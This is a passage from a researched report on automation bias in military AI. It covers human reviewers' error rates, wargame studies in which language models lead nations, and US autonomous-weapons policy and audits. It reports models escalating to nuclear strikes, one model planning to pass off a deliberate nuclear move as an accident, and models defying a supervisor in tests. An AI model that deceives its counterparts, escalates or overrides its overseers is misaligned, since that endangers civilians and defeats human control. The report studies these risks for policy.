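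This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Israeli officers who described approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong. But the finding and the reports could both be right, because participants in an experiment don't have to clear dozens of names before the end of a shift. The Israeli result also concerns willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a bad one. Reviewers could reject more targets proposed by software than by a colleague and still be no better at telling the wrong ones from the right ones.

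In an Australian experiment, simulated AI labels had almost no effect on officer cadets' decisions to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed 81 cadets film clips of a person who might be a threat. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and others had none. The labels made no significant difference, even for a second group of 27 cadets who saw darker, blurred footage.

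The cadets ignored the labels even though their own judgements were not always right. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. With clear footage, military clothing and a wrong label, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent for the rifle but only 32 per cent for the camera, so most cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve these decisions, though the labels may have had some effect that went undetected, particularly in the group of 27.

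By contrast, participants in a simulation described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reversed their judgements about who was an enemy and who was a civilian when a robot disagreed at random. Their images were deliberately ambiguous, whereas the Australian cadets may have felt sure of what they saw, even when they were wrong. People seem to use a machine's advice mainly when they doubt their own eyes, which is also when they are least able to check it.

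*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in hypothetical AI systems used in a major war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers also trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, remained under some human control and was subject to international regulation. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members overall questioned the merits of teaming with AI in a war against a near-equal opponent.

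The officers' scepticism is a poor predictor of how well they would catch errors. Skitka's students also doubted their aid, yet followed most of its wrong instructions. The officers' preference for precise systems could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

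### What helps people catch errors

Time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged whether two faces matched, saw a facial-recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 17.73 per cent of trials under high pressure and 14.79 per cent under low pressure, a small effect (0.23 standard deviations). Their accuracy improved because the system was good, but relying on a faulty system in the same way would have led them to adopt its errors. Difficulty had a similar effect in Horowitz and Kahn's study, where participants switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds.

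An aid does not necessarily free people's attention for checking, either. The students in Skitka's experiment found the work just as difficult with the aid as without it, and they did not track the moving target any better.

Displayed confidence can influence people whether or not the machine deserves it. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the experimenters had set the accuracy of the advice at random, regardless of the description. An army that labels a system "extensively tested" will get the same deference even if the tests took place in a different climate from the one where it uses the system.

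Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between trust in software and trust in human analysts and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional approvals are correct. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs make people verify the output independently. For the school in Minab, the most useful explanation would have been the age of the record, because a reviewer would then have known what to check.

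Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford, told Keating that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

Skitka tested several simpler remedies on 144 other students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to errors of either kind, although that person also had to solve multiplication problems, much as a real co-pilot would have other duties. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction and training students that they must verify also made no difference. Students who were taught about automation bias obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

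One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas a missing alert gives them no cue. Students who know about automation bias can look at the gauge whenever the aid tells them to act. To catch an event the aid has missed, they have to watch all the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to do.

Holding people accountable may help only if they accept the responsibility as their own. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in flight simulations. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

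Another possible remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn's participants always did this, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice only about 8 per cent of the time. Skitka's students saw the instruction first and followed about 65 per cent of the wrong ones. The order may account for part of that difference, but the tasks and the participants differed too. A proper test would randomly assign participants of the same kind to each order.

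Judging a case before seeing the software's answer also takes time, and it is possible only if the reviewer has something to judge. An analyst can describe a building from a recent image before seeing the software's label. But if the software chose the building from a database of thousands, the analyst has no earlier opinion of it to record.

### When review makes a good system worse

Human review can lower accuracy if the machine is better than the reviewer. Lushenko cites studies in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In one US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools produced battle plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). A planner who often overruled such a tool could easily have made its plans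 worse.

Suppose a system proposes 200 targets and 190 of them are correct. A reviewer catches half of the ten wrong ones but also rejects a tenth of the correct ones. The reviewer prevents five wrong attacks and loses 19 valid targets, so the share of correct decisions falls from 95 to 88 per cent. The review is still worth having if preventing one wrong attack matters more than losing 3.8 valid targets. Many commanders would accept that trade-off for a strike on a building, which they can usually postpone, but when a ship is under missile attack, rejecting a single true warning could lead to the loss of the ship.

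Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of harmful aversion to automation, saying that its Aegis system correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry supports their account only on the airliner's altitude, since its label in Aegis was "unknown, assumed enemy".

### Approval, supervision and preset limits

Under approval control, the main danger is a commission error. In the experiments, training about automation bias reduced such errors, and cadets made fewer of them than civilians did. Fewer commission errors would mean a higher catch rate in the earlier formula for expected wrong attacks. Skitka's students refused about 36 per cent of wrong instructions after the usual training and 57 per cent after learning about the bias. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, because the students always had accurate gauges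 to check against, while the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had no accurate source to check against.

A supervisor has the harder task of noticing faults that trigger no alarm. In Skitka's first experiment, students missed 41 per cent of unannounced events, even though they had been warned and six such events occurred in little more than an hour. A real supervisor may watch a system work correctly for months. If people check a machine less as it seems more reliable, they will be least attentive when the first serious fault occurs. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure how much worse people would do after months without a fault.

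The effect on the time to intervene could be large. In the earlier illustration, a faulty system under supervision made a wrong attack about every five minutes. Suppose each wrong attack gives the supervisor an independent chance of noticing the fault. If that chance is 59 per cent, as it was for the students, the supervisor will notice after an average of 1.7 wrong attacks, or about eight minutes. If it is 10 per cent, the average is ten wrong attacks, or about 50 minutes.

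False alarms teach people to ignore true ones, so adding more alarms is not a simple solution. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that earlier research found different effects from an aid's misses and false alarms. Making a fault detector more sensitive may therefore weaken the supervisor's response to it. If a system stopped itself unless the supervisor regularly confirmed what it was attacking, part of the job would become active checking, which is easier to train. These confirmations would also slow the system down, and a hurried supervisor could confirm without looking.

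Under preset control, safety depends on the people who check the target, area and duration beforehand. None of these studies tested that task. It probably involves both problems, since planners may accept a wrong target or overlook a village missing from the map.

### Students at screens and crews under fire

The difference between the West Point cadets and the civilians is a good reason not to apply civilian error rates directly to soldiers. But training does not always make people more critical of machines. The Patriot crew was trained to trust its system and might have done worse at catching errors than students whom an experimenter had just warned about an aid's faults.

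Laboratory experiments probably overstate how well people notice rare faults. Participants know they are being tested, expect tricks, and work for only a short session. Real crews are tired and may have seen no fault for weeks. Fear could make them look harder at a screen or fire sooner, and no experiment can ethically put participants in that kind of danger. However, experienced crews know what normal traffic looks like and can ask colleagues for help, which most of these experiments did not allow.

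The comparisons between conditions are therefore more likely to carry over to combat than the exact error rates. If time pressure makes students rely more on a machine, it probably does the same to soldiers. The study of professional pilots shows that experience does not remove the problem. When those pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Several of the Vincennes crew misremembered the airliner's altitude in a similar way.

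## Simulated crises in which AI models make the decisions

Experiments on automation bias show how people respond to a machine's advice, but experimenters usually decide beforehand when that advice will be wrong. Researchers study what a language model would choose in a crisis by having it play a national leader in a simulation.

The prompt specifies which country the model leads, what has happened so far and which actions it may take. The model replies with a choice and usually some written reasoning. In longer games, a program works out the consequences and adds them to the next prompt. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to peace in one run and war in another. Researchers therefore repeat each game to see how often each outcome occurs.

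### The simulations of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented countries, all run by the same model, for 14 turns of one day each. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and could take up to three a day besides sending messages. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

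"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" scored every action by its severity. A de-escalating action counted −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60, so 30 de-escalating actions were needed to offset one use of nuclear weapons. No model's score fell significantly over the two simulated weeks in any scenario. In the scenario without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and 0.21 per cent of its actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm, used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

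The total score can be a misleading guide to how violent a model was. In the scenario without a crisis, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without taking any violent action, while Llama 2 averaged 4.44 even though it used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, and its posturing and non-violent pressure added up. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are more useful for judging the risk of war.

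In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with people. They asked 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a simulated confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the first move, each team set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The experts' choices did not differ significantly when the briefing described the weapon as accurate or its crew as well trained. In the second move, the teams had to respond after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia.

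Three models then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. Among teams that had de-escalated in the first move, 65 per cent of the human teams acted aggressively after the accident, compared with 73 per cent of GPT-4's teams and about 85 per cent of the other two models' teams. The difference between the human teams and GPT-4's could be due to chance, because there were so few human teams. Nearly all teams that began aggressively, human or simulated, stayed aggressive.

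The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the prompt included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. But the researchers had told the models to imitate a human team, and a model might give different advice to an officer who asked for its own recommendation.

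### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play longer games against each other. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in each game they led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

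On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave these actions values from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

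The table counts both sides of each model's game against itself, except in the columns for wins.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

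At least one side escalated to the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher in 95 per cent of games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the options above that level are threats, so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack may be somewhat lower. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats, signals and attacks that Payne could follow into the next turn.

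GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. In the games with a deadline, which ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level all eight times. In one of these, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than a fixed limit, but acknowledges that an outsider cannot prove this.

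Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario. Two of the four deadline scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. According to one, the side striking first would probably survive and dominate, and the other included the phrase "all options must be considered". A contest over mining rights is a better test because its prompt did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still reached the level of a nuclear strike in both of its games. But under that prompt the loser would also get nothing, which may have mattered as much as the time limit. Payne adds that in the first-strike scenario, GPT-5.2 de-escalated in early rounds that had no enforced deadline. Those rounds would be the closest comparison, but the paper's list of games without deadlines does not include them.

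Payne also built in accidents by giving the game a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing any nuclear option a model chose with one that was one to three steps higher. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and, in the other, several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

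Accidents did more harm when the model had already escalated further. An accidental escalation of three steps would turn the mildest nuclear option, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, into a nuclear threat. The same accident would turn GPT-5.2's tactical strikes into the destruction of the enemy's capital. A leader who escalates less therefore limits the damage from a fault that nobody can prevent.

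Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. It could say so publicly, but in one case Claude planned to use an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Before an accident turned GPT-5.2's final warning into an attack, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as a failure to act on a danger that Gemini had itself described, but GPT-5.2 had chosen a threat, so even a perfect reading of its intentions would not have predicted the attack.

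Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The most conciliatory option any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7 per cent of all decisions. The rules partly explain the lack of concessions, since a side that conceded would usually lose territory, but GPT-5.2 showed restraint under the same rules even while it was losing.

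### Machines that decide and machines that advise

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame with human players. RAND's researchers considered what happens when people or machines make the decisions on each side, and when people or unmanned systems are physically present. In the wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This is risky because a player who hands over authority also gives up a chance to stop a mistake. A wargame like this can reveal such dangers but can't show how often they would occur.

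None of these studies compares a model that advises a person with the same model deciding alone, and such comparisons seem to be rare. Rivera and colleagues distinguish the two uses but test only models that act alone. They think advice is probably safer because a person reviews it, but warn that people may come to carry out the model's proposals with little thought. Fujimoto and Benz summarise tests in which models defied a supervisor, but these tests do not show what a human leader would have done with the models' advice.

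Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the escalation in these games human reviewers would approve. A cautious leader might reject nearly all of it, while a hurried one might accept it or escalate further than the model proposed, as some of the human teams in Lamparth's game could have done.

### How far the results depend on the test

GPT-5.2's results differed widely across three of these studies. It never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The opponent could not retaliate, a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition, even when its side was already winning.

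*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead gave eight models single multiple-choice questions, including 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Nuclear threats were much more common, at up to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap between these answers and Payne's games comes from the number of decisions. The games averaged about 31, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one such attack. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios, the models and rules that rewarded escalation.

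Small changes in wording can alter a model's decisions even within a single test. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. An instruction to write it in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, resulted in a rate of 37 per cent. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries stronger associations with the human cost of nuclear weapons, but five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

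The country's name also affected the models' choices. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

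Rivera and colleagues respond to the objection about prompts by calling their work a proof of concept, but they expect that real users would also give a model goals and background. Lamparth and colleagues treat the models' sensitivity to prompts as a finding in itself. This is the stronger reply, because an officer in a crisis will not word a question as carefully as a researcher would.

Another objection is that the menus invite escalation. Ten of Payne's 30 options were nuclear, as were two of the five in Jensen's crisis questions. A model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear option in 40 per cent of Jensen's answers, while the models tested did so in 8 to 23 per cent. Jensen and colleagues also repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an option. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about crises and 39 per cent of answers to other questions, usually to combine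 listed options or attach conditions. Across all the questions, 12 of the 40 alternatives they proposed differed from the model's usual answer. Eight of these leaned towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. The menus therefore distort the results somewhat, but do not create the willingness to threaten.

The lack of real stakes is a harder objection to answer. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real-world consequences, but a model may still treat an obviously invented country as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. In real use, such a model might refuse to help at all, which is a different problem from recommending a launch. Human experts in a wargame are not in danger either, so the lack of stakes alone does not explain any difference between them and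 the models.

Only Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players, and their sample leaned towards an American point of view. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts disagree so much that they would have needed answers from a wide range of people. They can therefore rank the models but cannot judge whether any of them threatens too often. Payne compares the models with the absence of nuclear weapons use in war since 1945, but notes that luck might explain this as much as restraint does.

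Developers have also already released newer models than any tested here, and newer models do not reliably escalate less. GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5 in 2024, but Fujimoto and Benz report escalation similar to that in Rivera's study among 12 later models. The exact rates will soon be out of date, but the sensitivity to wording has appeared in several generations of models.

### What a commander can do with such advice

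Despite promises to keep people in control of nuclear launch, a commander's staff can still ask a language model what to do. A single answer is weak evidence because the model may answer differently when asked again. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

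This variation between runs also makes it easy to get a preferred answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once, and could show the commander only that run. A commander should therefore ask to see every run. The advice may still be unsafe even if every run agrees. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

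Staff can test a model's advice by removing the deadline from the question, translating the text or describing the crisis from the opponent's side. A real deadline may be a good reason to act, but the commander should know if it is the only reason the model recommends force. Staff should also ask directly for options that Payne's models never offered, such as a concession, and ask whether the opponent's last move could have been an accident. It may also help if the commander writes down a judgement before reading the model's answers.

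These checks take time, and no one makes them when a model acts by itself. The model could also set off an exchange with an opponent's automated forces before anyone has read its reasoning. If a crisis may leave only minutes to decide, staff have to test the model beforehand. They should use the same version, instructions and documents as they will in the crisis, because a model set up for a headquarters may behave differently from the one researchers tested.

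## What policies require of commanders and what audits find

Staff can test a model's advice before a crisis only if someone gives them the time and people to do it. Armed forces set such duties in written policy. The most detailed public example is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023.

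### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

Under Department of Defense rules, a service that wants an autonomous weapon needs permission from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

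Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. The design must account for risks to anything that is not a target and keep the likelihood and consequences of failure low. Before fielding, they review the test results and check whether trained operators can understand the displays. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and programmers must be able to correct unwanted behaviour quickly.

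A later version needs new approvals if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings differ "substantially" from those of the approved one. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and the service that wants the weapon must also submit it for approval. This is a weak point for software that learns from data, because retraining can change its behaviour while its mission stays the same. In Shaya's experiments, adding training images for most vehicles more than halved the accuracy for the few that got no new images. A service could easily regard such an update as routine.

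The testing requirement is broader than senior review and covers every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Each must go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the risk of unintended engagements to be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves it to the head of research to have minimum thresholds set. The threshold strongly affects how much testing is needed. Demonstrating a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 uses, for example, would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

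The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to stop. This rule can limit the number of wrong attacks even when nobody has noticed the fault. However, it sets no maximum period or area, so a commander could comply fully whether he gives a drone ten minutes over a stretch of sea or ten hours over a province.

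Services must certify that operators have suitable training, and displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs by itself. Such a display might have helped the Patriot crew whose battery shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003. Commanders must use each weapon in a way consistent with its testing, approval and the training of its operators.

All these duties serve the general requirement that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase or require a person to approve each attack, so a commander may be able to meet the requirement even under preset control. This flexibility is reasonable because a ship's last-ditch gun and a drone over a city need different kinds of supervision. But it also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a weapon is being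 used with too little human judgement.

### Weapons and software outside the review

Several kinds of autonomous weapon need no senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases, but not the duty to test.

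These exemptions seem to cover most of the weapons examined in the official accident inquiries. The Patriot and Aegis systems defend bases and ships, and their operators either approve engagements or can stop them. The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons or to unarmed platforms, such as the drone boats that collided off California. The senior review therefore concentrates on new kinds of weapon. That is reasonable if novelty is the main danger, but the best-documented deaths involved established systems in ordinary defensive use.

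The largest exclusion is for systems that "are not weapon systems", which appears to cover most decision-support software in a headquarters. That software is still subject to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but those are much more general.

| Duty | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support software outside a weapon system |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Before development and before fielding, unless exempt or waived | None |
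| Testing | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy, and further tests after changes | A principle that testing should continue throughout the software's life |
| Time and area | Must finish within the limits, stop or ask an operator | None |
| Training | Service certifies the operators | A principle that staff should understand the technology |
| Switching off | Clear procedures for operators | A principle that people can deactivate a system that misbehaves |

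This boundary mattered in the strike on the school in Minab. A cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the directive applied to the missiles, which hit the building they were aimed at. It apparently did not apply to Maven, which had recommended the building, and so did not require the improvements Central Command later made to Maven.

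For weapons that contain AI, the directive requires tests of whether the AI is robust and whether programmers can quickly retrain it on new data. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in stating that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it, though the criticism is fair for software that only proposes targets.

Changing what counts as a weapon could close the gap. CSIS recommends treating the whole software-run sequence from detection to attack as a weapon system. Programs like Maven might then need testing and certified users, but officials would have to decide whether the weapon system also includes the intelligence databases that feed it.

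### The overdue rewrite and the Senate's proposal

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version was publicly known in early December. The version of 25 January 2023 therefore appears to still be in force, although the Pentagon has not confirmed this.

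The memorandum itself covers decision-support systems. It requires all AI that national-security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also orders standard testing methods for such AI, but tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" without specifying what those are. Its paragraph on accountability makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech and privacy but doesn't mention attacks on the wrong target.

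In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the pace and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving software that recommends targets. He also warned that an adversary might provoke accidents with hastily fielded systems, because an accident could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the committee completed on 10 June. The bill would make "human judgment" more specific by requiring systems to allow supervision, provide ways to intervene, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But the committee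 urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill's provisions would become binding only if they remain in the final act.

The most useful provision for estimating accident risk is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Even if the repository were classified, the armed forces' own analysts could use it to compare systems, provided they also had records of how often each one was used. Crews would also have to report their own mistakes, which they may not do if a report can end a career.

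### What auditors found

On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO found that the office in charge of the programme, that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), had problems with coordination and staffing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts as of February 2026.

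The Pentagon had 378 recorded uses of AI that month, or 126 for each filled post. That ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because the services and agencies do most of the work themselves and the CDAO's staff mainly provide guidance. But the council where these organisations discuss Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration".

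GAO also asked ten organisations about one AI use each. Four replied that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases out of 378 cannot show how common these gaps are. A missing requirement also doesn't prove that a system is unsafe, since its engineers may still have tested it carefully. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because quick intervention depends on somebody watching the output.

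The Pentagon accepted both of the audit's recommendations, to define how the council works and to address the staff shortage. But an earlier GAO recommendation, that the department finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, was still open.

The office that oversees realistic weapons tests has lost far more people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to another GAO audit described in Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. The office's staff warned that services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

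Many of those programmes probably involve no autonomy. Those that do must still be tested, because Directive 3000.09 requires testing whichever route a weapon takes. But the service then largely checks its own work while under pressure to deliver. The Senate bill would make this same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

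Even less is known about the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that a 2019 Congressional Research Service report found no weapon known to have gone through it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons. Perhaps few weapons needed a review, or the reviews were secret. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever rejected or changed a dangerous design.

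These documents show what people must do and how many are available to do it, but not how many accidents the rules have prevented. Filling the seven empty posts would help only if the new staff found faults that others had missed and could get them fixed. Auditors could measure this by comparing the faults reviewers found with those that appeared in service, across weapons reviewed more and less thoroughly.

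### Faster adoption and a new command

While the posts were vacant, the Pentagon was trying to adopt AI faster. In its January 2026 strategy, it called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. According to GAO, the strategy set new development timelines and required the department to measure what new AI adds to a mission. It also redefined Responsible AI to include using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

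That policy led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. The law and Directive 3000.09 allow such weapons under certain conditions, so the dispute was over whether a supplier may set a stricter limit than the government does. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a system during a battle but also removes a safeguard that did not depend on the chain of command.

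On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). In a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the officials setting up the command give 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. Creating the command requires an act of Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass one. The approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and its wording does not mention accidents or human control.

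A single command could make accidents more or less harmful. If it buys the same drones for every service, one software flaw could affect all of them at once. But it would also have a complete list of the affected units, making them easier to ground. Under the current directive, its commander would have the same duties as any other combatant commander, including using each weapon only as its testing and approval allow. Someone in the new headquarters would need the authority to ground a fleet on incomplete evidence, and the public plans do not name such a person.

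Targeting doctrine may be moving in the same direction. In June, the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) relayed a Western press report that revised American doctrine allows for a future shift to systems in which AI initiates action under human control. The doctrine reportedly stresses that people initiate action at present. This second-hand account from an interested party is weak evidence of what the doctrine contains.

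### The Geneva talks

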